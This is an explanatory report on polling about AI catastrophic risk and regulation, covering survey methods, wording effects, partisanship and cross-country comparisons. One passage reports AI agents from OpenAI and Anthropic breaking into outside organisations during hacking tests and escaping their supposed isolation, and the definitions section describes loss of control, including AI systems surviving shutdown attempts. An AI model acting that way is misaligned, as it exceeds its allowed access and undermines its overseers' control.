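# Public Opinion on AI Regulation and Catastrophic Risk

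## The terms, the events and how opinion polls work

The study of public opinion on AI and catastrophe examines how likely people think it is that artificial intelligence will cause a disaster, what they want governments to do about it, and whether governments take notice. The field is young and mostly American. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023 and found that the great majority surveyed US adults as a whole. They knew of no survey series that had tracked American attitudes to AI over time. Germany had one, with about a thousand respondents a month between 2020 and 2024, and British government bodies have run several. Claims that American opinion has shifted therefore often rest on different questions put to different samples.

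### Catastrophe, extinction and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or larger, such as mass deaths or the collapse of power grids and payment systems. Existential risk is the extreme case, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild.

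Legislators use a much lower threshold. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Under it, a risk is catastrophic if a developer's model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to a California Assembly bill analysis, the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things. *California's SB 53*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), lists these as including giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, and escaping the control of its developer or user. This threshold is far below human extinction, so support for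 a law against "catastrophic risk" is weak evidence of belief in extinction from AI.

Loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is harder to define. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control", whether people passively hand control over or AI systems actively undermine it. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a far broader definition. Read literally, it covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, and chatbots do this daily. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), reviewed the definitions, found no consensus, and proposed a scale instead. It placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence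 (how hard the harm is to stop). "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as with extinction. The paper notes that the boundaries between these categories are rough.

An AI system would need more than capabilities to reach the upper end of that scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, lists three conditions. The system must have the relevant capabilities, such as working alone for long periods and surviving attempts to shut it down. It must also tend to use them against people's intentions, either because someone directs it to or because training gave it goals that nobody intended. And it must operate in a setting that gives it enough access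 and permissions to do serious damage. In February 2026, before the events of the summer, the panel judged that AI systems at the time posed no immediate risk of this kind, partly because agents still failed on longer tasks.

### Possible, likely, worrying, worth a rule

Polls often fail to distinguish between believing that a catastrophe is possible, thinking it likely, worrying about it, and wanting a particular rule because of it. A person can hold some of these views without the others. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may not worry about it but still want strict rules, because they consider even that chance too high when everyone could die. Someone else may expect a catastrophe but oppose a rule because they think officials will write it badly.

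Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, measured several of these in one US poll of 2,407 adults in 2023. In that poll, 59% agreed with the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence warning about extinction published that year, and 26% disagreed. Yet Rethink Priorities' *AI surveys* reports that 68% would say they worried at most a little in daily life about AI's negative effects. Asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction this century, people most commonly answered about 1%, while the median was 15% and the mean 26%. Many answers were near zero, but a smaller group gave very high numbers, which raised the mean. Quoting only one of these figures can therefore make the public look calm or terrified. In a follow-up study, 36% of those who disagreed with the Statement thought that other priorities mattered more, which a person can think while accepting that the risk is real.

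Careful questionnaires ask about each issue separately. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked separate questions about a pause on some AI research, regulation like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), worry about AI, and the chance of extinction within 10 and 50 years. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used one seven-point scale to rate AI from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" and another to measure whether respondents thought AI requires regulation. By contrast, an item in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of likely US voters, asked respondents to agree or disagree that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. Because the item combines two claims, an "agree" answer doesn't show which one led the respondent to agree.

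Whether people concerned about AI support a rule also depends on what they think of the rule itself. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of attitudes in the context of European Union rules, found that interest in AI was associated with greater awareness of those rules but did not directly lead to support for regulation. Support depended largely on whether respondents thought existing policy was adequate.

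### The rules that pollsters ask about

Six kinds of rule come up again and again.

- Disclosure: developers must publish specified information, such as how they test for dangerous abilities.
- Mandatory testing: a model must undergo safety tests before its developer may release it.
- Licensing: a company needs the government's permission to build or sell certain systems, roughly as drug makers need approval for a new medicine.
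- Liability: a developer must pay for harm that its system causes.
- A pause: developers stop some kinds of work for a fixed time or until they meet a condition.
- A ban on superintelligence: nobody may build AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, either ever or until they can show that it is safe.

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, its core requirement is that companies publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, and it applies to only about five to eight companies. Polls do not clearly separate bans, pauses and licences. The option that the AI Policy Institute labelled an "outright ban" barred systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which many people would call a pause. The institute's statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until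 they can demonstrate control could describe a licence just as well as a ban.

Pollsters also ask who should make the rules. In the United States, this question is about preemption, which is when a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. People also disagree about when to make the rules. That dispute centers on the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects.

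### Events from 2023 to 2026

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that calls "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Critics answered that speculation about extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing, and that companies benefit when the public thinks their products are immensely powerful. The Statement proposes no rules, so a person can agree with it without supporting regulation.

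In the summer of 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, entered the computers of outside organisations. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that there were about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents and that about 700 agents joined the attack. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during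 cybersecurity tests*, 2026). These incidents fall far short of strict loss of control on Stix and colleagues' scale, but they gave the public actual cases to consider instead of the hypothetical ones in earlier polls.

Calls to slow down then came from inside the industry. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", as ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. But three days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat (2026) in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

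Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the US midterm elections on November 3, as Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, and St. George (2026), in *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, reported. A poll's date limits which events could have influenced its answers. The AI Policy Institute questioned its respondents on June 10 and 11, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so their answers cannot be a reaction to it.

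### Samples, weights and the margin of error

Pollsters question perhaps a thousand people and infer from them what millions think. The inference is cleanest with a simple random sample, in which every member of the population has the same chance of selection. Luck will still push the sample's answer a little above or below the true figure, and the margin of error describes how far. For a share *p* of *n* respondents, the usual margin at the 95% level is

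1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters normally quote it for *p* = 0.5. With 1,007 respondents, it is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,007) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. If a pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a result within 3.1 points of the true figure.

The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 people in June 2026 and reports a margin of error of 4.2 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 3.1 points, and the difference is probably due to weighting. Suppose people over 65 make up 30% of a sample but only 20% of voters. The pollster can correct for this by counting each of them as two-thirds of a person and everybody else as about 1.14 people. This makes the result less precise, because it depends more on some respondents than on others. The institute weighted its sample by gender,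 race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. It does not explain how it calculated its margin, but if weighting accounts for the whole difference, the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 545 people (0.25 × (1.96 / 0.042)² ≈ 545).

That is enough for a result such as 78% against 8%, but results for subgroups are less precise. The poll included about 339 Republicans, and the same calculation gives them a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so a gap of a few points between the parties may be due to chance.

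The margin also assumes random selection, but the institute used online panels that people choose to join, as many surveys do. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18% of the surveys they could classify used probability samples, in which everyone has a known chance of selection, while 43% recruited online without any quotas or adjustments. Weighting can correct for a sample with too many graduates, but not for a trait that nobody measured, and people who answer online surveys for small rewards may well differ from other people in how they feel about AI. The institute points out that YouGov, an established pollster, repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results. This is somewhat reassuring, but YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so the comparison would not reveal a fault common to both.

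A poll's result can depend far more on who is sampled than on how many people are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares two surveys that used the Statement's exact wording. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. A 30-point gap is too large to be due to chance at those sample sizes, though the surveys also differed in timing and context. The margin of error also doesn't account for the effects of question wording. One such effect is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents. Pollsters try to avoid it by using a forced choice between alternatives.

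### Opinion, salience and behaviour

Even a perfect sample would show only what people say when a pollster raises the subject. Opinion is the side a person takes. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with the cost of living, health care and other issues. Behaviour is what they do about it, such as how they vote, whether they write to a legislator and whether they stop using a product. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, 88% of questions were about what people know or believe about AI, 4% about their emotions and 7% about their behaviour. The researchers warn that a person's lack of support for a use of AI does not show how likely they are to act on that view, in politics or in daily life.

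In the 2026 midterms, voters' opinions on AI data centers, the importance they gave the issue and their votes did not always match. These data centers are the large computing sites that train and run AI models. They were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Big majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most Republicans opposed one too, but they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Some of those candidates may have shared their view, so the vote does not prove that the issue had no influence. Opposition to a data center also does not measure concern about catastrophic risk. In CBS polling earlier in the year, people's doubts about a local data center reflected its expected effects on the environment and resources.

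## What national polls find about AI catastrophe and regulation

In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, 2026, 62% of registered US voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. The poll followed a summer of news about AI agents breaking into company networks, but roughly the same share of voters had held that view in August 2025, according to *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, a Reuters story reprinted by CNA.

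In the same poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for competition from foreign workers, 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. Among Democrats, 80% supported stricter government regulation of AI, as did 61% of Republicans. Most voters (57%), including a third of Republicans, said the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or had not taken them seriously at all, and 54% said the same of Congress.

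### Six in ten since 2023

Reuters and Ipsos have asked Americans about AI's threat to humanity since the first months of ChatGPT. In May 2023, 61% believed AI could threaten civilization, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023) reports that 22% disagreed and 17% were undecided, in a sample of 4,415 adults. In August 2025, the poll asked instead whether AI could risk the future of humankind, and 58% feared it could while 20% disagreed, according to the trade magazine Government Technology.

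The rise from 58% to 62% between the last two polls may not reflect a change in opinion, because the 58% appears to describe all adults, while the 62% describes registered voters. In the August 2025 poll, 75% of respondents were registered to vote at their current address (Ipsos, 2025). If 62% of those people and 46% of everyone else feared for humankind, the overall figure would be 58%. A gap of that kind is plausible, because Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) found voters more sceptical of AI than non-voters. When Reuters compared only voters, it found hardly any change.

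The 2023 question is harder to compare with the later ones because it was about a threat to civilization, which is less extreme than a threat to humankind. The three polls therefore don't form a proper trend line, but they make a steep rise since 2023 unlikely, unless the change in wording hid it.

The August 2025 poll has a better sample than most. Ipsos surveyed 4,446 adults from a panel it recruits by probability sampling, and it reports a margin of error of 1.5 points. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67% expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately not be able to control. This is close to what researchers mean by loss of control, although respondents could also have had job losses or fake videos in mind. In the same poll, 47% said AI is bad for humanity, according to Government Technology. So at least 11% of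 the sample feared that AI could endanger humankind but did not call it bad for humanity. Presumably they thought the danger was real but remote, or that the benefits were large.

### Could happen, or likely to happen

Other polls from the autumn of 2026 also found majorities worried about AI's worst effects. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The 73% is higher than the 62% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, probably because "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer about something that "could potentially" happen. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported on a Politico poll in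 which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity.

The share drops when pollsters ask what is likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that *The Argument*, an American magazine, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In it, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, less than half the 62% who said AI could put humankind at risk. Jain's headline uses "could" for an answer about what is likely, which shows how easily the two are confused. The larger figure is also useful, because it includes people who don't expect a catastrophe but will listen to an argument about one without dismissing it as science fiction.

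Americans worry more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports similar results from a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on September 16 to 18. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. The distinction matters for policy because a rule that keeps dangerous abilities away from criminals may do little about a system that escapes its developer's control.

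The oldest detailed American baseline is a YouGov survey of 2,000 adults from June 2018, well before ChatGPT. The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe commissioned it and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They described machines that outdo the typical human at almost every economically relevant task, and asked what the long-run effect on humanity would be. Twelve percent chose the worst option, "extremely bad" and possibly human extinction. Another 22% expected the effect to be bad on balance, and 26% expected it to be good.

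The difference between that 12% and the 62% of 2026 doesn't show a fivefold rise, because respondents in 2018 chose the one outcome they expected, while those in 2026 said whether an outcome was possible. Jain's 27% is the closest recent comparison, but Zhang and Dafoe asked people to suppose that the technology existed and gave them a milder bad option, while *The Argument* asked about extinction outright. Expectations of disaster have probably grown since 2018, but these two polls can't show by how much.

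The 2018 survey is a better guide to attitudes on control. It found that 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots need careful management. In Quinnipiac's poll of September 2026, 91% thought it at least somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. The statements differ, and neither mentions a specific rule or a tradeoff, so both were easy to agree with. Still, the wish for some kind of control was already widespread in 2018, before most people had used a chatbot and long before any AI agent had attacked a company.

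### How many want more regulation

In two 2026 surveys, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked adult citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. It interviewed 1,330 people between February 17 and March 20, and 1,320, largely the same people, between June 16 and July 19. In the spring, 65% said too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). By the summer, the share saying "too little" had reached 68%.

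That 3-point rise may not reflect a real change. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full table of results, puts the change at 2.5 points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to +7.2. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a small fall to a fair-sized rise. The center also publishes its design effect, the factor by which weighting and similar adjustments increase the variance of an estimate. In the summer it was 1.67, which widened the margin of error for the whole sample from 2.7 points to 3.5.

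The majority for regulation shrinks or disappears when people are asked about the future. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, a group of academics known as CHIP50, asked people in all 50 states whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI, 41% said not far enough, 27% said too far and about a third were not sure. In every state, more people said not far enough than too far. Only 1% were unsure in the Annenberg survey, but CHIP50 listed "not sure" as an answer and asked for a prediction about rules that mostly did not exist yet. The CHIP50 result suggests that many Americans who lean towards regulation have given the matter little thought.

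Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 9% were against. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20. In that poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. In October, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported.

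These results don't show that people want regulation because they fear a catastrophe. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect over the next ten years on 13 areas of life. People were most negative about personal privacy and data security, where 69% expected a negative effect and 6% a positive one, followed by children's safety online (61% negative) and jobs (58% negative). For medical research, 57% expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one. The list did not include mass death or loss of control, so people who said the government had done too little may have had any of the listed areas in mind. The Pew Research Center's published questions also lean towards everyday harms. In June 2025, it asked how concerned people were for society about several effects of AI, and 51% were extremely or very concerned that people would get worse at doing things on their own (Pew Research Center, 2025).

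Ipsos came closer to asking people why they support regulation in its August 2025 poll. 68% said the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety, and 61% said it should do so to ensure economic stability. "Public safety" could cover both a faulty driverless car and an engineered pandemic, so the 7-point difference is weak evidence of how people view extinction risk. But it suggests that people find physical danger at least as acceptable a reason for regulation as economic instability.

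People who are pessimistic about AI are more likely to want regulation. In the Annenberg spring survey, 83% of those who thought AI's effect on the country would be very negative said the government had done too little. But so did 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and harm, and 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. A large part of the support for regulation therefore comes from people who are fairly hopeful about AI.

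### Party, age, sex and use of AI

The table's Wisconsin column comes from *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025. The column shows the share of all respondents, 49%, who rated the risk to society at one of the top two points on a five-point scale.

| Group | Government has done too little, June–July 2026 (%) | AI's effect on the US will be negative, June–July 2026 (%) | High risk to society, October 2025 (%) | Federal rules will not go far enough, 2025 (%) |
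|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Eom and colleagues | CHIP50, in Stanford HAI |
| Democrats | 80 | 41 | 49 | 45 |
| Independents | 61 | 46 | 50 | 37 |
| Republicans | 58 | 36 | 47 | 40 |
| Youngest adults (18–25 in Wisconsin, otherwise 18–29) | 74 | 47 | 57 | 38 |
| Aged 65 and over | 70 | 30 | 44 | 51 |
| Men | – | – | 45 | 41 |
| Women | – | – | 51 | 40 |
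| Did not use AI in the past month | 71 | 54 | – | – |
| Used AI many times or almost every day | 63 | 29 | – | – |

Democrats and Republicans differ far more over what the government should do than over how dangerous AI is. In Wisconsin, they were 2 points apart on the risk to society. CBS News likewise found that views on AI did not closely follow party. The gap on regulation was 22 points in the Annenberg summer survey and 19 in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, although a majority of Republicans in both also wanted more regulation.

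One reason may be that, with Donald Trump in office, saying "the government has done too little" criticizes his administration, which some Republicans who would like stricter rules may not want to do. The CHIP50 result only partly fits this explanation. Its question also concerned the federal government under Trump, yet Democrats and Republicans were just 5 points apart, perhaps because it asked what regulation would do rather than what the government had failed to do. A long-standing partisan difference over business regulation could produce the same pattern, and these polls can't separate the two explanations.

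AI has not become as partisan an issue as immigration. Annenberg asked in the spring whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better job than him in eight policy areas. 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better on AI regulation. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 points on immigration and 76 on inflation. AI regulation also drew the most answers of "about the same", at 24%.

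Democrats and Republicans differ more clearly when a question involves jobs or other countries. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults in June 2026 found that 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about AI taking a job in their household (The Star, *Half of Americans fear AI*, 2026). In a May poll of voters, Fox News (2026) found that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public interest first. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. The split over coordination could matter more for catastrophic risk than the one over jobs, because a frontier model built abroad could do damage in the United States.

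Figures for independents deserve little weight. In Annenberg's press release on the spring survey, 72% of independents said the government had done too little, but in its later table for the same survey, 61% did. The later table groups independents with people who gave no party, which may explain the difference. This combined group has only 162 people, so the margin of error is around 10 points either way.

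The youngest adults were the most pessimistic in both surveys that asked about harm from AI, but they were no more supportive of regulation. In Wisconsin, 57% of those aged 18 to 25 saw a high risk to society, against 44% of those over 65, and the Annenberg survey found a similar decline with age. On regulation, young and old differed by 4 points in Annenberg's data, which is well within chance, and in the CHIP50 survey the over-65s most often feared that regulation would not go far enough. The surveys do not show why. Young adults may expect more harm because they have more of their working lives ahead of them, or they may trust government less.

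In Wisconsin, women saw somewhat more risk than men, 51% to 45%, a difference slightly larger than chance alone would usually produce. Men and women held similar views on federal regulation, though more women were unsure, 35% to 31%. The gap was wider on AI weapons systems. In a Fox News poll, 43% of men and 31% of women were comfortable with them, but 93% of voters wanted a human to make the final decision on a strike that could kill people.

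The clearest division is between people who use AI and people who don't. Among Americans who had not used it in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may make people calmer about it, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. Most heavy users still wanted rules, with 63% saying the government had done too little.

### How the United States compares

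International surveys mostly measure whether people feel nervous about AI, expect benefits from it and trust governments to handle it, and few ask about catastrophe. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. According to Stanford HAI, 59% of them thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said these products made them nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous than people in Southeast Asia.

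Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey, compared with an average of 54%. The share was 39% in Great Britain, 42% in France, 49% in Germany and 81% in Singapore. The wording matters here too. When Pew asked in the same year about regulating AI effectively rather than responsibly, 44% of Americans trusted their government to do it and 47% did not.

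Many of the people who say the government has done too little to regulate AI must also doubt that it would regulate responsibly. They may want rules from somebody else, such as independent auditors or a state, though 52% chose the federal government when Annenberg asked in the spring who should take the lead. Another 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure.

Europeans view the European Union, which has passed its own AI law, more warmly, though their views vary by country. In Pew's survey of 25 countries in the spring of 2025, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Within the EU, trust was among the highest in Germany and the Netherlands and among the lowest in Greece and Italy. A survey by Ipsos and Google asked people to choose between advancing science and medicine through AI and protecting affected industries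 through regulation. Just over half chose advancing science in both the United Kingdom and the United States. The question presented regulation as a way to protect industries and as an alternative to medical progress, so it doesn't measure demand for rules on catastrophic risk.

For a Russian poll, the research company Russian Field and the science site Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online from November 3 to 6, 2026, whether fears that AI's further development could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026), 18% called the fears definitely justified and 41% called them rather justified. These add up to 59%, though the newspaper gives the total as "more than 60%". Another 31% thought the fears exaggerated, and 10% found it hard to answer.

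About six in ten Russians consider the fear of losing control of AI reasonable, close to the 62% of American voters who said AI could get out of control and endanger humankind. The Russian question did not mention the future of humankind, which makes it easier to agree with, but it offered "exaggerated" as an equal alternative, which should lower agreement. Still, the comparison suggests that the worry isn't a product of American politics or of American AI companies' warnings to their own public.

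In Russia, 49% of people aged 18 to 29 called the fears justified, compared with 68% of those over 60. In Wisconsin, by contrast, young people saw the most risk. The wording of the questions may explain the difference, because "risk to society" may make young Americans think of the job market in a way that "escape human control" does not. Or the generations may really differ between the two countries. Either way, these results don't support a general claim that the young or the old are more afraid of AI.

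### Why belief in the danger barely moved

American voters' belief that AI could endanger humankind changed little between August 2025 and October 2026, even though AI agents attacked real companies and the head of a leading AI company called for a slower pace during that period. Some of the several possible explanations can be checked against the polls.

Surveys of this size can detect large shifts in opinion but may miss smaller ones. Annenberg's confidence interval for the change in support for regulation includes a rise of 7 points, and Reuters describes its two results only as roughly the same. But between Annenberg's two rounds, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, with a confidence interval for the increase of 7 to 17 points. If belief in AI's dangers had risen by a similar amount, the Reuters/Ipsos series would have shown it.

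Annenberg's second round closed on July 19, the day before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face, so the small change in support for regulation can't reflect the public's reaction to that discovery. Quinnipiac polled both before and after it. In March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the share was 53%. Americans had soured on AI before the summer's incidents, and their pessimism on this measure did not increase afterward.

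Inattention is a weak explanation. In September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, and some who followed that story may not know what happened at Hugging Face. Even so, a good part of the electorate must have heard that something had gone wrong.

A better explanation is that most people had already accepted the possibility. By May 2023, 61% of Americans said AI *could* endanger humankind, and 22% disagreed. A break-in by AI agents might raise someone's estimate of the likelihood of disaster from 5% to 10%, but they would still answer yes to that question. Pollsters could detect the change only by asking about likelihood more than once. *The Argument*'s 27% could serve as a baseline, since the magazine asked its question a few weeks before the attack.

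Results from other questions support this account. Napolitan News Service (2026) found that the share of registered voters who called programs like ChatGPT good for America rose from 35% in June 2023 to 48% in July 2025, then fell to 39% in March 2026. Belief that AI could be catastrophic hardly changed over the same period, so it probably doesn't depend, as approval does, on how AI seems to be going at the moment.

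International attitudes also shifted once and then settled. In Ipsos' yearly survey, the share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 50% and 52% in the next two years. Part of the rise may come from a change in which countries were surveyed. Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026) also describes little movement in 2026. ChatGPT may have affected attitudes more than the attack by agents did because people could try it themselves, while the attack was a news story about a company most of them had never heard of.

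The kind of harm probably mattered as well. The agents broke into computers, people stopped them, and nobody died. A reasonable person could conclude that AI companies are careless without concluding that humanity is in greater danger. In September, nearly three-quarters of Americans worried that the companies had not done enough, which fits that reading. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. That increase is in the direction one would expect, but it is small and may be due to chance.

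People may also have changed their minds in both directions, leaving the totals about the same. In Annenberg's data, individual answers are less stable than the totals. On AI's expected effect on the country, the correlation between a person's spring and summer answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that people's answers kept exactly the same pattern. Some of that instability is careless answering, and some is probably real change. The share of Americans who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% between the two rounds, which counts against the idea that incidents frightened some people while growing use of AI reassured others. The explanations with the most evidence are the low bar set by the word "could" and the limited harm that the incidents did.

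## How wording, trade-offs and sponsors change the answers

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 1,690 American adults, in which 89% said they would support making AI companies publish their safety test results and 11% were opposed. When asked whether the government or the companies should have the final say when they disagree about safety, 35% weren't sure, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe.

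Some of the people who can't answer those questions probably also lack a firm view on publishing test results. But when Verasight asked about publishing them, it offered only four answers, two for and two against.

### How a question can inflate support

Leaving out a "don't know" option exaggerates how many people have an opinion more than it changes the balance between supporters and opponents. Verasight also found 89% support for independent review of the most powerful systems before companies deploy them. A week earlier, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safeguards, had asked likely voters about a bill requiring safety tests before release, and let them answer "not sure". Support was 71%, with 13% opposed and 16% not sure. Among those who took a side, 85% were in favor, which closes most of the 18-point gap between the polls.

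Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, is harder to correct for. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) lists all the questions and answers from that survey. In it, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Both statements favored control, so a respondent who agrees with everything adds to both totals. Showing half the sample the opposite statement would have revealed how many such people there were.

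Opponents of state regulation can benefit from acquiescence too. In November 2025, TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, reported that 68% of voters agreed that state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI. When the AI Policy Institute offered three options on state laws in June 2026, 16% chose to bar states from regulating AI. The 52-point difference is probably due in large part to the question format, though TechNet asked only about security standards and some people may have changed their minds between the two polls.

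Many questions also describe a rule without mentioning its possible drawbacks. Eight of the institute's questions gave arguments for and against a policy, and support ranged from 55% to 71%. That is well below the 82% to 86% for statements presented without arguments, but the policies also differed.

In 2023, pollsters asked about the same proposal, a pause on some AI research, in several ways. YouGov found 58% to 61% support across three versions, including 60% for the version that gave an opposing argument. Rethink Priorities then used more neutral wording, telling respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed an open letter for a pause, rather than more than 1,000 as in one YouGov version, and that other leaders disagreed. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed. More balanced wording therefore reduced support by up to 10 points, but supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one.

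Even a question that names a cost may not pose much of a trade-off. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in AI, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (cited in Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, 2026). But people who already think AI is moving too fast would count slower development as a benefit. Falling behind China is a more serious cost to many Americans. In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute and YouGov found that 67% would restrict how powerful AI models can become despite that risk, while 14% disagreed. Vox reported that the pollsters worded the China argument five different ways and a majority rejected it each time.

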